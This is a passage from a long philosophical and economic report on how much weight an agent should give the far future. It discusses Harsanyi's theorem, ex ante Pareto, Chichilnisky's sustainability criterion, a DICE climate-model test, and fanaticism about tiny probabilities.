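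The far-future part offers to give up its 50 in the small universe in exchange for 10 more in the large one. The near-term part would then get 100 in the small universe and 40 in the large one, so its expected budget would rise from 50 to 70. The far-future part's expected value would rise from 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50,000 = 25,025 units to 0.5 × 60,000 = 30,000.

| Near-term and far-future money, small universe | Near-term and far-future money, large universe | Expected near-term budget | Expected far-future value |
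|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 | 25,025 |
| 100 and 0 | 40 and 60 | 70 | 30,000 |
| 100 and 0 | 0 and 100 | 50 | 50,000 |

In the last row, each part gets the whole budget in one universe. The near-term part's expectation is the same as at the start, and the far-future part's is almost twice as high as it was.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) defines ex ante Pareto as the principle that an option is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for some. "Ex ante" means the comparison uses each person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. If we apply the principle to the two parts, the trade is better than the even split.

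An agent with a fixed total weight of 50% is indifferent to the trade. Suppose that in both universes it scores each part from 0, when that part gets no money, to 1, when it gets all 100. The even split has an expected utility of ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5, and the trade has the same expected utility, ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.5. If the near-term part also lost one unit of its money in the small universe, both parts would still gain from the trade, but the agent's expected utility would fall to 0.4975 and it would refuse. Holding the weight at 50% in every universe therefore violates ex ante Pareto, as long as each part cares about amounts of value.

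### Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955 shows how general this problem is. As Kosonen explains it, the theorem has three premises. The first is that what is better for each individual follows the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the second is that what is better overall follows them too. Roughly, these axioms require that any two options can be compared, that the comparisons are never circular, that mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't reverse their order, and that no outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it decides a choice. The third premise is ex ante Pareto.

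From these premises it follows that overall utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Harsanyi was writing about people in a society, but the theorem also works for the two parts of an agent. If the parts count amounts of near-term value n and far-future value f, the agent's utility must have the form

U = an + bf,

where a and b are constants. One unit of far-future value is then worth b/a units of near-term value in every universe. This is a constant per-unit weight.

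Extending the example slightly shows why the weight can't vary. Suppose the agent treats one unit of near-term value as worth p units of far-future value in the small universe and q units in the large one, where q is greater than p. Take x units of near-term value away in the large universe and add y units in the small one, and offset each change in the far future at the agent's own rates, so that the agent is indifferent to both. The near-term part gains overall if y is greater than x. The far-future part gains qx in the large universe and loses py in the small one, so it gains overall if y is less than (q/p)x.

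Since q is greater than p, some value of y always satisfies both conditions. In the example, p is 1, q is 1,000, x is 10 and y is 50. The conclusion still holds if the universes aren't equally likely, though the amounts change. Using the same rate in both universes is the only way to rule out every such trade.

But a constant rate gives one part almost the whole budget once the agent knows the size of the universe. At any rate between 1 and 1,000 units of far-future value per unit of near-term value, the near-term part gets everything in the small universe and the far-future part gets everything in the large one. Above that range, the near-term part gets everything in both universes, and below it, the far-future part does.

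The result is more extreme with realistic numbers. Suppose 10¹⁰ near-term lives are at stake, and the future could hold either 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ lives with equal probability. To make the far future's expected total value equal the near term's, an agent could weight each future life at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of a near-term life. All future lives together are then worth 20 billion near-term lives if the future can be large, but only two if it must be small. In the small case, the agent would give up humanity's whole future to save three people, even though it gave the far future half of the total weight in expectation.

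Relaxing the premises slightly doesn't help much. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if violations of Pareto are allowed up to a set size, overall utility must still be within half that size of a weighted sum. An agent whose exchange rate changes a thousandfold between universes is far from any weighted sum, so its violations of Pareto can't be small.

The argument also does not need all the axioms for the overall ranking. Cibinel describes a related result that replaces them with statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out better whatever happens. Statewise dominance, ex ante Pareto and some weak assumptions together also require ranking policies by a sum of individual utilities.

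### The replies to Dai

Some readers of Dai's post questioned the parliament itself. One thought that delegates who could make deals might as well agree on a single goal, and that the best deals would allocate resources according to what people later discover. Another answered that the delegates had no reason to protect the far future in every case. Eve's delegates always want Tom's to have less power, and Tom's delegates would gladly give up power in a short future to get more in a long one.

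A third commenter saw a general problem with time. If the parliament votes separately on each action, it can't trade a vote today for a vote next year, so all the theories may do worse than they could have. If it instead decides everything at once, it becomes even harder to use in practice and needs a plan for every way the agent's confidence in each theory might change. The commenter guessed that deciding everything at once was still better.

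Dai conceded that his argument made him more sceptical of the parliament, but he thought other ways of handling moral uncertainty faced the same problem. An agent that forbids trade between its moral theories may choose an option that some of them consider worse than an alternative and none considers better. He also suggested that there may be no correct way to act under moral uncertainty.

Dai raised the puzzle again under Manheim's post in 2021. He wrote that if the parts of a person trade, one of them will end up with almost all the votes when the size of the universe becomes clear, and that if they don't, they resemble people who ignore the gains from trade. He had found no satisfactory answer. One participant replied that the bargain might suit some human-like species, but that the parts of a human couldn't keep to it.

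William Kiely made the same objection in more detail, arguing that in the large universe, the near-term part would have to sacrifice so much that the person might be less productive for years. The far-future part might then never receive its side of the deal, so it should not give up anything in the small universe. This is a good objection to a deal about one person's effort, but a weak one for a foundation, which can move money without becoming less productive.

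Kiely also thought that no imaginary deal was needed. In Kiely's view, a philanthropist who divides money equally while unsure of the universe's size should give more to the far future after learning that the universe is vast, because the opportunities there have become more valuable. This holds for anyone with a constant per-unit weight, but not for an agent with a fixed total weight, who values each future life less as the possible number of lives grows. Unlike Dai's trade, Kiely's reply gives no reason to reject that agent's view, because it assumes that the view is wrong.

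In *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, richard_ngo (2019) asked for further reading. Dai replied that philosophers had hardly discussed his question, though he considered it a central open problem in moral uncertainty. A year later, Manheim answered that he and Anders Sandberg hoped to partly address it in a paper they were writing. Their argument that the future's value must be finite, described in the third section, helps with infinite universes, but it doesn't stop the trade, because the two universes in the worked example are both finite and differ only by a factor of 1,000.

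Dai accepts in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* that a total utilitarian may have reasons to reject the trade. He suggests that they could then look for ways to influence universes larger than ours, where more value might be at stake.

### If the far-future part cares about shares

A defender of the fixed weight can reply that the worked example gives the far-future part the wrong goal, and that it should care about the share of potential achieved instead of the amount of value. With that goal, it expects to achieve 50% of the potential in each universe before the trade. After the trade, it expects 0% in the small universe and 60% in the large one, an average of 30%. It therefore rejects the trade, so the agent no longer violates ex ante Pareto by keeping the even split.

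Harsanyi's theorem doesn't count against this agent either. Its utility function is still a weighted sum of its two parts' utilities, with constant weights. The exchange rate changes between universes because the far-future part's own utility is the share f/F. The theorem restricts how the parts' utilities are combined, but not what those utilities are.

A far-future part with a bounded function may accept or reject the trade, depending on how quickly the function flattens. Suppose its utility is f/(f + c). If c is 50, the trade lowers its expected utility from 0.75 to 0.50, because the even split already brings its utility close to the maximum in the large universe. If c is 50,000, the trade raises its expected utility from 0.25 to 0.27. In both cases, the agent can satisfy ex ante Pareto between its parts by doing what the far-future part prefers when the near-term part agrees.

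The fixed weight is consistent, but the agent needs a reason to care about the share of potential value achieved. A LessWrong commenter considered a similar rule for moral uncertainty, which would rescale every theory so that the total value at stake is the same under each. The commenter worried that this would favour theories that are easy to satisfy, such as one on which only your happiness tomorrow matters. A share-of-potential function has a similar bias towards universes in which little is possible.

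For example, suppose again that the future could hold either 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ lives, that 10¹⁰ near-term lives are at stake, and that the weights are 50/50. One extra future life is worth 10⁻⁴ near-term lives in the small universe and 10⁻¹⁴ in the large one. Even if the small universe has a one-in-a-million probability, it provides 99.99% of the expected value of an extra life. An agent choosing between projects that each save a set number of future lives should therefore base its choice almost entirely on how well they work in the small universe. An agent that counted every life equally would focus almost entirely on the large universe if the projects could save far more people there.

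Preventing extinction is different, because it saves the same share of the future in both universes if humanity would use each universe's potential equally well. When valuing extinction prevention, an agent who gives the future a fixed total weight therefore counts each universe in proportion to its probability.

### The same problem for persons

An agent can decide what its far-future part cares about, but not what is good for the people who will live in the far future. Suppose Alice will be born in 200 years whether the universe is large or small. A policy would give her two more good years of life if the universe is large, take one away if it is small, and affect nobody else. If the two possibilities are equally likely, Alice gains half a year in expectation. Assuming that this makes the policy better for her, ex ante Pareto implies that it is better overall.

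An agent with a share-of-potential function rejects the policy, even though it is better for the only person involved. If the large universe has 1,000 times as much potential, gaining two years there counts for as much as gaining 0.002 years in the small one, which doesn't make up for losing one year in the small one. Neither part of the agent has a reason to accept the policy, because it doesn't affect the near-term part and it lowers the expected share for the far-future part.

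Kosonen shows that a bounded function of total well-being leads to the same kind of conflict. In her first example, one person faces a gamble in which she might gain slightly more well-being than she might lose. The gamble is good for her if what matters to her is its expected well-being. But where the social utility curve flattens sharply enough, the possible loss lowers the utility of the whole outcome by more than the possible gain raises it.

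The problem remains even if people are as cautious about their own well-being as the agent is about the total, as Kosonen's second example, *Alice and Others*, shows. Suppose the gamble is worth taking when Alice is the only person who exists. Now add many other people whose lives are very good in the state where she wins and neutral in the state where she loses. With enough of them, total well-being in the winning state gets so close to the top of the curve that her gain adds almost nothing. Her loss still counts as much as before, because neutral lives don't change the total. The agent should now refuse the gamble, although Alice's prospects are the same and the choice doesn't affect the others.

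Her general argument doesn't depend on Alice's attitude to risk. If accepting an even chance of gaining or losing a given amount of well-being were never worse than refusing it, however much well-being already existed, each further gain of that size would add at least as much utility as the one before. Utility would then rise without limit, so a function with an upper limit must sometimes rank accepting the gamble below refusing it. By similar reasoning, a function with a lower limit must sometimes rank accepting above refusing. How much well-being other people have makes no difference to what is good for Alice, so the function's ranking can't match hers in every case.

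Kosonen doesn't conclude that bounded functions are wrong, because simply adding up well-being also conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. If there is no limit to how many people might exist, the total has no upper limit, but Harsanyi's axioms require utility to have one. She finds that ignoring very small probabilities violates ex ante Pareto too. On LessWrong, *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* offers a bounded function of total welfare as a workable option for finite populations, but questions whether welfare should be added up at all. It says that, apart from the intuition that two of a good thing are twice as good as one, any defence of adding up welfare, or of utilitarianism in general, seems either to assume its conclusion or to rely on arguments that also undermine utilitarianism. This would be a bigger problem for a utilitarian than for Manheim, whose proposal already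 departs from adding up everyone's welfare equally.

The remaining option is to reject ex ante Pareto. Mongin (2017) objects that people can agree about an option for incompatible reasons, and thinks such "spurious unanimity" shouldn't count in its favour. His objection is especially strong when people disagree about probabilities as well as values, as when two people both favour a bet because each is sure of winning it. But Tom and Eve, who want different things, agree on how likely each universe is, so both can gain in expectation without either being mistaken. The two parts of one agent also share their probabilities.

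Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, raises a problem that matters more for future people. What someone can expect from an option may depend on how we describe them. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal chances of winning a race with a prize of 10, and the alternative is to give each of them 6. The alternative is better for Ann and for Bob, who each expect 5 from the race, but worse for "the winner", who is certain to get 10. Mahtani argues that the ex ante Pareto principle gives inconsistent results unless we restrict which descriptions we may use. Using names is a natural enough solution for Ann and Bob, but nobody born in 200 years has a name yet, and it isn't obvious what would make someone in the large universe the same person as someone in the small one. If no one could exist in both, Alice's gamble would be impossible, though the trade between the agent's two parts would remain.

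### Destroying potential to improve the score

A share-of-potential function can also reward an agent for making the future smaller. This happens if F means the most that is *still* attainable, because the agent can then raise f/F by lowering F.

Suppose humanity could still achieve 10¹⁶ future lives and is on course for 10¹⁵, which gives a score of 0.1. The agent could permanently close off most of the places where people might settle, reducing the attainable total to 2 × 10¹⁵ lives and the actual total to 9 × 10¹⁴. The score would rise to 0.45, even though a hundred trillion fewer people would live. With weights of 50/50 and a near-term range of 10¹⁰ lives, the agent would sacrifice up to 3.5 billion near-term lives to do this. It could get a perfect score by reducing the attainable total to one life and ensuring that this life was lived.

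Fixing F at the start removes this incentive. The agent chooses a starting date and sets F to the most that the laws of physics and the resources available on that date would have allowed, so nothing it does later can change F. With F fixed, closing off the places for settlement lowers the score from 0.1 to 0.09, as it should.

Fixing F also means that the agent doesn't rescale scores after potential is lost. If a disaster leaves only a thousandth of the original potential, the best remaining future scores 0.001. The difference between that future and an empty one is then worth only ten million near-term lives, even though the agent still gives the far future half of the weight.

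## Can the weight stay fixed as time passes?

An agent who fixes F at a starting date must also decide when the far future begins. In the examples so far, it begins 100 years from now, so the boundary moves later as time passes. In 2026, the year 2150 is in the far future, but by 2060 it is only 90 years away and falls in the near term.

### A boundary that moves with the agent

Suppose an agent splits the weight 50/50, sets N at 10¹⁰ and F at 10¹⁶, and scores both periods linearly. A far-future life is then worth a millionth of a near-term life. In 2026, the agent sets up a fund that can save either 1,000 people in 2150 or 100,000 people in 2300. Both dates are more than a century away, so a life saved on either date counts the same, and the agent plans to wait until 2300.

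After 2050, the year 2150 is less than a century away, so the 1,000 lives now count in full, while the 100,000 lives in 2300 are together worth a tenth of a near-term life. The agent now decides to spend the money in 2150 after all, although it has learned nothing new. It would give up 999 lives to break a lock on the fund that, in 2026, it would have given up at most a tenth of a near-term life to keep in place until 2300. Its preferences lack time consistency, which requires that the plan an agent judges best today still looks best later if the agent learns nothing new.

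Economists have studied a milder version of this problem, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in people's plans for their own lives. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Welfare Foundations of Discounting*, take the standard formula from earlier work by Phelps and Pollak and by Laibson:

U = u(0) + β × [δu(1) + δ²u(2) + δ³u(3) + …].

Here u(t) is the utility of consumption t years from now, δ is the ordinary yearly discount factor, and β is an extra factor that reduces the weight of everything after the present. Sáez-Martí and Weibull cite an estimate from American data of β = 0.55 and δ = 0.96. A person with these weights who is offered 10 units of utility in year 10 or 12 in year 11 plans to wait, because 12 × 0.96 is about 11.5. When year 10 arrives, the 12 units are worth only 12 × 0.55 × 0.96, or about 6.3, so the person takes the 10.

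The agent with the fund has the same kind of weights. Its δ is 1, its β is one millionth, and the drop comes after a century instead of after the present year.

Ekeland, Long and Zhou (2015), in *A new class of problems in the calculus of variations*, explain why exponential discounting avoids such reversals. If a year that is t years away has weight e^(−rt), then moving forward by T years multiplies every remaining weight by the same number, e^(rT), so the ranking of the remaining options doesn't change. Other weights that depend on distance from the present don't have this property. Letting the weight fall gradually over several centuries would therefore soften the agent's reversals without removing them.

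The reversals may not be a mistake. Sáez-Martí and Weibull show that someone with β = ½ acts exactly like a person who cares about their own total welfare in every future period, with weights that decline exponentially. If the "agent" is a series of generations, each may have good reason to care most about its own century, and the reversals are disagreements between them. But a foundation that sets up a fund for 2300 still needs to know that its successors will want to spend the money differently.

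### A fixed calendar date

The agent can avoid reversals by choosing a calendar date, such as the end of 2126, and keeping it. A life in 2150 is then worth a millionth of a life in 2100, no matter when the agent compares them.

The drawback is that the date needs a justification. Saving one person on the last day of 2126 would be worth as much as saving a million people the next day. With a moving boundary, the drop is just as abrupt, but people's weight depends on how close they are to the agent in time. The year 2126 matters only because it comes a century after the agent made its choice. One could defend the date by saying that almost everyone alive today will be dead by then, but people alive in 2100 could make the same argument for a later date.

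Another problem is that a calendar date protects people from being sacrificed for the far future only until that date arrives. After 2126, the near-term score can no longer change, and everyone the agent can still help belongs to the far future. If the far-future score is linear, all these people count equally, so the agent acts like a total utilitarian. It would sacrifice nearly ten billion people alive in 2130 to lower the risk of losing 10¹⁶ future lives by one in a million. Later generations could protect themselves by choosing new dates, but then the boundary would be moving again, in jumps.

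### Chichilnisky's two axioms

In 1996, an economist proposed a criterion that needs no date, because it places the far future beyond every date. Chichilnisky, in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, considers an endless series of generations. Chichilnisky, in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, gives the definitions in a form that is easier to follow. Each generation has a utility between 0 and 1, and a welfare criterion W gives every endless stream of utilities a number. W must rise whenever any generation becomes better off and the others stay the same. It must also satisfy two axioms:

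- **No dictatorship of the present.** The present dictates if, whenever W ranks one stream above another, there is some generation after which nothing that happens to anyone could reverse the ranking.
- **No dictatorship of the future.** The future dictates if W ignores what happens to any finite number of generations, so that only the endless remainder counts.

Exponential discounting violates the first axiom. Suppose the discount rate is 2% a year and one stream beats another by a thousandth of a year at full utility. Since utility can't exceed 1, everything after year T is worth at most 50 × e^(−0.02T) years at full utility. By year 576, this is too small for any later change to either stream to reverse the ranking. A smaller margin or a lower discount rate only makes that date later.

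The long-run average of utility has the opposite problem, because a thousand generations of misery leave it unchanged as long as endless good generations follow. Giving each generation the same weight doesn't work either, because each of N generations would get a weight of 1/N, which falls to zero as N grows without limit.

Chichilnisky proves that some criteria satisfy both axioms. They have the form

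W = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + λ₃u₃ + … + φ(u),

where the weights λ are all positive and have a finite sum, and φ(u) is the level that utility approaches in the long run. Some streams never approach a level, such as one that alternates between 0 and 1 for ever. For these, a mathematical result called the Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees that φ can still give a value, though it doesn't say which.

A further theorem covers every criterion that satisfies the axioms, is continuous, and trades one generation's utility against another's at a rate that doesn't depend on how well off they are. It shows that each is a weighted sum of the generations' utilities plus a term that stays the same when only finitely many generations' utilities change. The idea comes from the finite case, where one could give generations declining weights and add extra weight to the last one.

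Asheim and Ekeland (2014), in *Generations playing a Chichilnisky game*, use a simple version. In this report's notation, with w as the weight on the long run, it is

W = (1 − w) × r × (discounted sum of utility) + w × (limit of utility).

Multiplying the discounted sum by r gives it the same range as the limit, 0 to 1, so w is a fixed total weight on the indefinitely distant future. Unlike Manheim's 50%, w applies to the level of utility rather than the number of people who enjoy it, and to a far future that includes no particular year.

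Asheim points out in *Sustainable Intergenerational Preferences* that the axioms therefore protect the present and the infinite future but not the generations in between. For example, suppose utility falls from 1 to 0 in year 1,000, stays there until year one million, and then recovers fully. With r at 2%, the lost years have two billionths of the discounted weight, and the limit of utility doesn't change. If w is 50%, the agent should accept this catastrophe in return for raising that limit by just three billionths.

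### Why a best plan may not exist

Suppose people have a utility of 0.6 every year. At any time they can start a transition that lowers utility to 0.4 for fifty years and then raises it to 0.7 forever. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the transition lowers the discounted sum but raises the limit. The table gives W when w is 50%.

| Start of the transition | Discounted part | Limit | W |
|---|---|---|---|
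| Now | 0.510 | 0.7 | 0.6052 |
| Year 100 | 0.588 | 0.7 | 0.6439 |
| Year 200 | 0.598 | 0.7 | 0.6492 |
| Year 500 | 0.599996 | 0.7 | 0.649998 |
| Never | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each postponement makes the discounted part larger and leaves the limit at 0.7. W gets closer to 0.65 but never reaches it, and W falls to 0.6 if the agent never makes the transition. Whatever date the agent chooses, a later one is better, so no best plan exists.

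The agent will also repeat the calculation later. If it plans to start in year 200, it will find in year 200 that waiting another two centuries looks better. If it keeps postponing, it never starts and ends up with 0.6, which is worse than if it had started immediately.

Asheim and Ekeland find the same problem in the standard model of economic growth, in which people divide output between consumption and investment. People can improve any plan by first spending long enough on the path that is best under discounting and then moving towards the long-run level. Ekeland and colleagues add that if long-run utility has no upper limit, W can be infinitely high, because people can save until they reach any level of utility. Chichilnisky's assumption that utility stays below 1 rules out an infinite W but not the postponement problem.

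One remedy is a discount rate that falls over time. For an economy that lives off a renewable resource, Chichilnisky reports that a best plan exists only if the discount rate approaches zero. That plan approaches the "green golden rule", the highest utility that people can sustain for ever. In the example above, delaying the transition is no longer worthwhile once the rate averages less than 0.81% over the next fifty years, because the lasting gain then outweighs the fifty lean years.

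Chichilnisky considers falling discount rates realistic, citing tentative evidence that people discount at 15% or more over periods of up to about five years and at only about 2% over a century. But if the rate depends on distance from the present, it leads to reversals, as quasi-hyperbolic weights do. If it depends on the calendar date instead, the agent again has to justify its choice of dates.

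Chichilnisky (2009), in *Avoiding Extinction*, offers another remedy. By her existence theorem, a best plan always exists if the available paths share a limit on how much they can vary, for instance on how fast consumption can change. She justifies this limit by arguing that physical systems can't adapt faster than a certain speed. In her proof, the limit makes the set of available paths compact, and a continuous function always reaches its maximum on a compact set.

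This condition isn't strong enough. If utility in the example moves between its levels gradually, over ten years each time, every path respects the same limit on how fast utility can change. Postponing the transition still raises W, so there is still no best date. Requiring every path to come close to its final level by the same deadline, such as year 300, would be strong enough, because it would give the agent a latest possible start date. But the deadline would be another calendar date that needs a reason.

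In the same paper, Chichilnisky argues that maximising W is equivalent to maximising the discounted sum under the condition that utility must not end up below a set level. The weight on the long run then equals the marginal utility of a resource at the point of its extinction, which is how much an extra unit would be worth when hardly any is left. This interpretation doesn't prevent postponement, because people who must eventually reach a utility of 0.7 can do so at any date, and the discounted sum always favours a later one.

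### Disagreement between generations

Even when a best plan exists, later generations may reject it. As the date of evaluation moves forward, the discounted part gives more weight to any given year, while the weight on the limit stays the same.

For example, let r be 2% and w 50%, and suppose people in year 100 could lower their utility by 0.5 for one year to raise everyone's utility by 0.005 from some very distant date onwards. The gain adds 0.0025 to W, whenever the agent calculates it. The sacrifice lowers W by only 0.0007 when the agent calculates it today, so it belongs in the plan. But it lowers W by 0.005 when calculated in year 100, so the people who would have to make the sacrifice refuse.

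If the agent kept using today's weights forever, then by year 1,000 the discounted part would have only two billionths of the limit's weight, and people would have to live almost entirely for the infinitely distant future. The calendar date of 2126 had a similar effect.

The difficulty also arises without limits. Ekeland and colleagues find the same disagreement between successive decision-makers when they replace the limit with a second discounted sum whose rate is very low. They also note that a society may have no constant discount rate even if each of its members has one. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) proposes judging a project by the least favourable of many discount rates, with a penalty for implausible ones. This criterion is also inconsistent over time.

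If no plan binds later generations, each generation must choose what suits it best, given what it expects the others to do. Asheim and Ekeland study this as a game in the growth model and look for equilibria, which are sets of strategies that no generation has a reason to depart from. Some of their proofs are only sketches.

When people start with little capital, they save exactly as much as they would under discounting alone, even if w, the weight on the infinite future, is 99%. No generation can raise the long-run level by itself, because its successors would consume any extra capital it left them.

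When people start with a large stock, such as an untouched forest, the weight can lead them to conserve more. Each generation may leave the stock alone if it expects later generations to do the same as long as nobody has started running it down, and to keep running it down once somebody has. If people only discounted the future, at 2% a year, they would reduce a large stock until one more unit of it added 2% of a unit to its yearly growth. If w is 50% and generations coordinate well, they stop when an extra unit adds 1%, which leaves a larger stock.

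Asheim and Ekeland consider this pattern attractive because it doesn't require poor generations to save heavily for richer ones. But Ekeland and colleagues find a continuum of equilibria, so the criterion alone doesn't determine how much people will conserve.

Asheim recommends a different rule, which he calls sustainable discounted utilitarianism. It weighs the present against the future only when the present is worse off, and otherwise gives priority to the future. Asheim and Ekeland report that the rule's best plans in the growth model are consistent over time. The drawback is that making the present generation better off doesn't always count as an improvement. The future's weight also isn't fixed, because it depends on whether the present or the future is worse off.

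### Will anyone be there?

Under the first axiom, discounting counts as a dictatorship of the present. Ng (2003) disagrees in *Appropriate discounting of future utilities need not be the dictatorship of the present*. The chance that people will exist a trillion to the power of a trillion years from now is close to zero, and he argues that giving their interests a weight close to zero for that reason isn't dictatorship. He objects that Chichilnisky's criterion gives people in "year infinity" more weight than their chance of existing would justify.

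The objection is even stronger in terms of expected utility. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year for ever, the chance that humanity never dies out is exactly zero. If utility is zero after extinction, the expected limit is then zero under every plan, and the weight w doesn't affect any choice. The limit can matter only if the risk falls fast enough. If it started at 0.1% and fell by 1% of its current value each year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of lasting for ever. But Sandberg and Manheim's argument from physics, described in the third section, implies that nothing of value can last for ever.

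Chichilnisky conceded in 1997 that life on Earth will end, but argued that her criterion points in the right direction even in a finite world. If people count every generation equally up to some final date, then the later that date is, the longer their best plan stays close to the green golden rule. Plans based on a constant positive discount rate don't come close to it.

This is a good reason to care about what people can sustain, but it doesn't support a fixed weight. Counting every generation equally over a million years gives everything after the first century 99.99% of the weight, and that share changes with the time span. The extinction discounting that Chichilnisky defended with Hammond and Stern in 2018 is close to Ng's position.

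Ng's objection matters much less for Manheim's proposal. If the far future begins in 100 years, people will probably be there.

### A test in a climate model

*Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship* (Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky, 2017) applied the criterion to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. The model calculates how much of the world's emissions to cut in each decade, given the cost of the cuts and the damage from warming. Its standard version discounts utility at 1.5% a year.

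A computer model can't run forever, so Botzen and colleagues replaced the limit with undiscounted utility in 2200. They weighted the discounted sum by α and utility in 2200 by 1 − α. The theory doesn't determine α. When they gave the final term a weight of one sixtieth, which they describe as equal to the weight of every other period, the results were the same as under ordinary discounting, so they tried extremely small values of α.

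| Criterion | Emissions cut in 2015 | In 2055 | In 2105 | Highest warming reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting only | 16% | 27% | 44% | 3.5°C |
| Every year counts equally | 25% | 41% | 67% | 2.6°C |
| α = 10⁻⁹ | 18% | 27% | 46% | 3.3°C |
| α = 10⁻¹⁰ | 5% | 29% | 100% | 2.8°C |
| α = 10⁻¹¹ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0°C |
| Only 2200 counts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0°C |

When the final term has 99.9999999% of the weight, the recommended policy hardly changes. When it has 99.999999999%, the recommended policy is to stop all emissions in 2015. Botzen and colleagues stress that "small" is relative, because the effect of α depends on how the model measures utility and damage. The percentages are importance weights, in the sense of the third section, because nobody scaled the two terms to the range that climate policy can affect. If someone did, an even split would probably correspond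 to an α in this narrow region.

The row for 10⁻¹⁰ resembles the postponement in the earlier example. People cut emissions less in 2015 than under ordinary discounting, then stop them entirely around 2100. The fixed final date means a best plan exists, but that plan still favours the earliest and last generations over those in between. Botzen and colleagues suggest this is a reason to prefer counting every year equally, which spreads the cuts more evenly and doesn't require anyone to choose a discount rate or α.

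If only utility in 2200 counts, people should be at least as well off at the end as under any other criterion. Yet the model gives world output of $322 trillion in 2195 in that case, compared with $815 trillion when every year counts equally. Warming in 2195 is also 1.4°C lower when only 2200 counts, which should reduce damage and, if anything, raise output. Botzen and colleagues report that every run found a true optimum and that moving the final date by one period made no difference, but the most extreme rows may reflect the model more than the criterion.

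The results also depend on other assumptions. Botzen and colleagues tried a damage function under which 6°C of warming destroys about half of output. With α at 10⁻¹⁰, peak warming falls from 2.8°C to 2.2°C. If the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide, peak warming rises to 3.1°C, even though people cut emissions more in the early decades.

Lowering the discount rate from 1.5% to 0.1% can make the recommended policy less strict. With α at 10⁻¹¹, it raises peak warming from 1.0°C to 2.0°C. A lower rate makes the discounted sum larger, so the final term has less influence at the same α. An analyst who changes the discount rate must therefore choose a new α to keep the far future's influence the same.

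## What does a cap do to choices about risk and very large futures?

Most of the calculations so far used a linear score for the far future. A curved score with an upper limit also changes how much risk the agent will take, because a future of moderate size already earns nearly the maximum score. One example is the exponential curve from the third section, g(f) = 1 − e^(−f/c), with c set at 10¹² lives.

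| Far-future lives | Score |
|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 0.095 |
| 10¹² | 0.632 |
| 3 × 10¹² | 0.950 |
| 10¹³ | 0.99995 |
| 10¹⁶ | almost exactly 1 |

Under the cap, enlarging a future of 10¹³ lives to 10¹⁶ adds less than 0.00005 to the score. If extinction would leave the far future empty, the agent gains more by cutting extinction risk by 0.005 percentage points. For an agent that counts every life equally, the same enlargement is worth 999 times as much as the original 10¹³ lives.

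The agent is just as cautious about gambles. A certain future of 3 × 10¹² lives scores 0.950. A gamble with a 94% chance of a larger future and a 6% chance of nothing can't score more than 0.94, so the agent turns it down however many lives the larger future contains. An agent that counts lives would take the gamble if the larger future contained more than about 3.2 × 10¹² lives.

Much of this caution comes from the shape of the curve. On the flatter curve f/(f + c), the certain future scores only 0.75, so a 76% chance of a large enough future is better. If the score is linear in the share of potential achieved, with F at 10¹⁶, the certain future scores 0.0003, and any chance above 0.03% of achieving the full potential is better. Under every capped score, some probabilities are too low for any prize to make up for.

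### Tiny chances of enormous value

Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that, however small a chance and however good a certain outcome, some prize is large enough to make the chance the better option. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, gives the example of a donor with $2,000. The donor can buy malaria nets, which will certainly save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. A donor who adds up lives and maximises the expected total must fund the research, even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the nets would save a billion people. A large enough finite number of blissful lives leads to the same choice.

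*Introduction to expected value fanaticism* describes a potion that will almost certainly kill you at once, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving you, your family and your friends a trillion years of happy life each. That is a thousand years each in expectation, so a fanatic would drink it.

Per-unit weights of a fixed size don't prevent fanaticism. Suppose an act has a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing 10²⁴ future lives. An agent who counts all lives equally values the act at a trillion lives, and one who gives each future life a weight of one millionth still values it at a million. If the chance were a million times smaller, making the number of lives a million times larger would restore the act's value. Under a fixed total weight of 50%, with N at 10¹⁰, the act is worth at most a hundredth of a near-term life, however many future lives are at stake. An agent with this fixed total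 weight wouldn't give up even one near-term life for a chance below 1 in 10¹⁰ of anything in the far future.

Most people find that refusal sensible, but Wilkinson doubts that our intuitions about tiny probabilities are very reliable. He cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict on a fingerprint match when the chance of a false match is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in 1,000,000. In another experiment, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. If we can't tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000,000, our reaction to a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance is weak evidence of what that chance is worth.

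### The devil's trades

Avoiding fanaticism also has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

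Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness.** For any certain prize and any positive probability, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability.
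- **Intransitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

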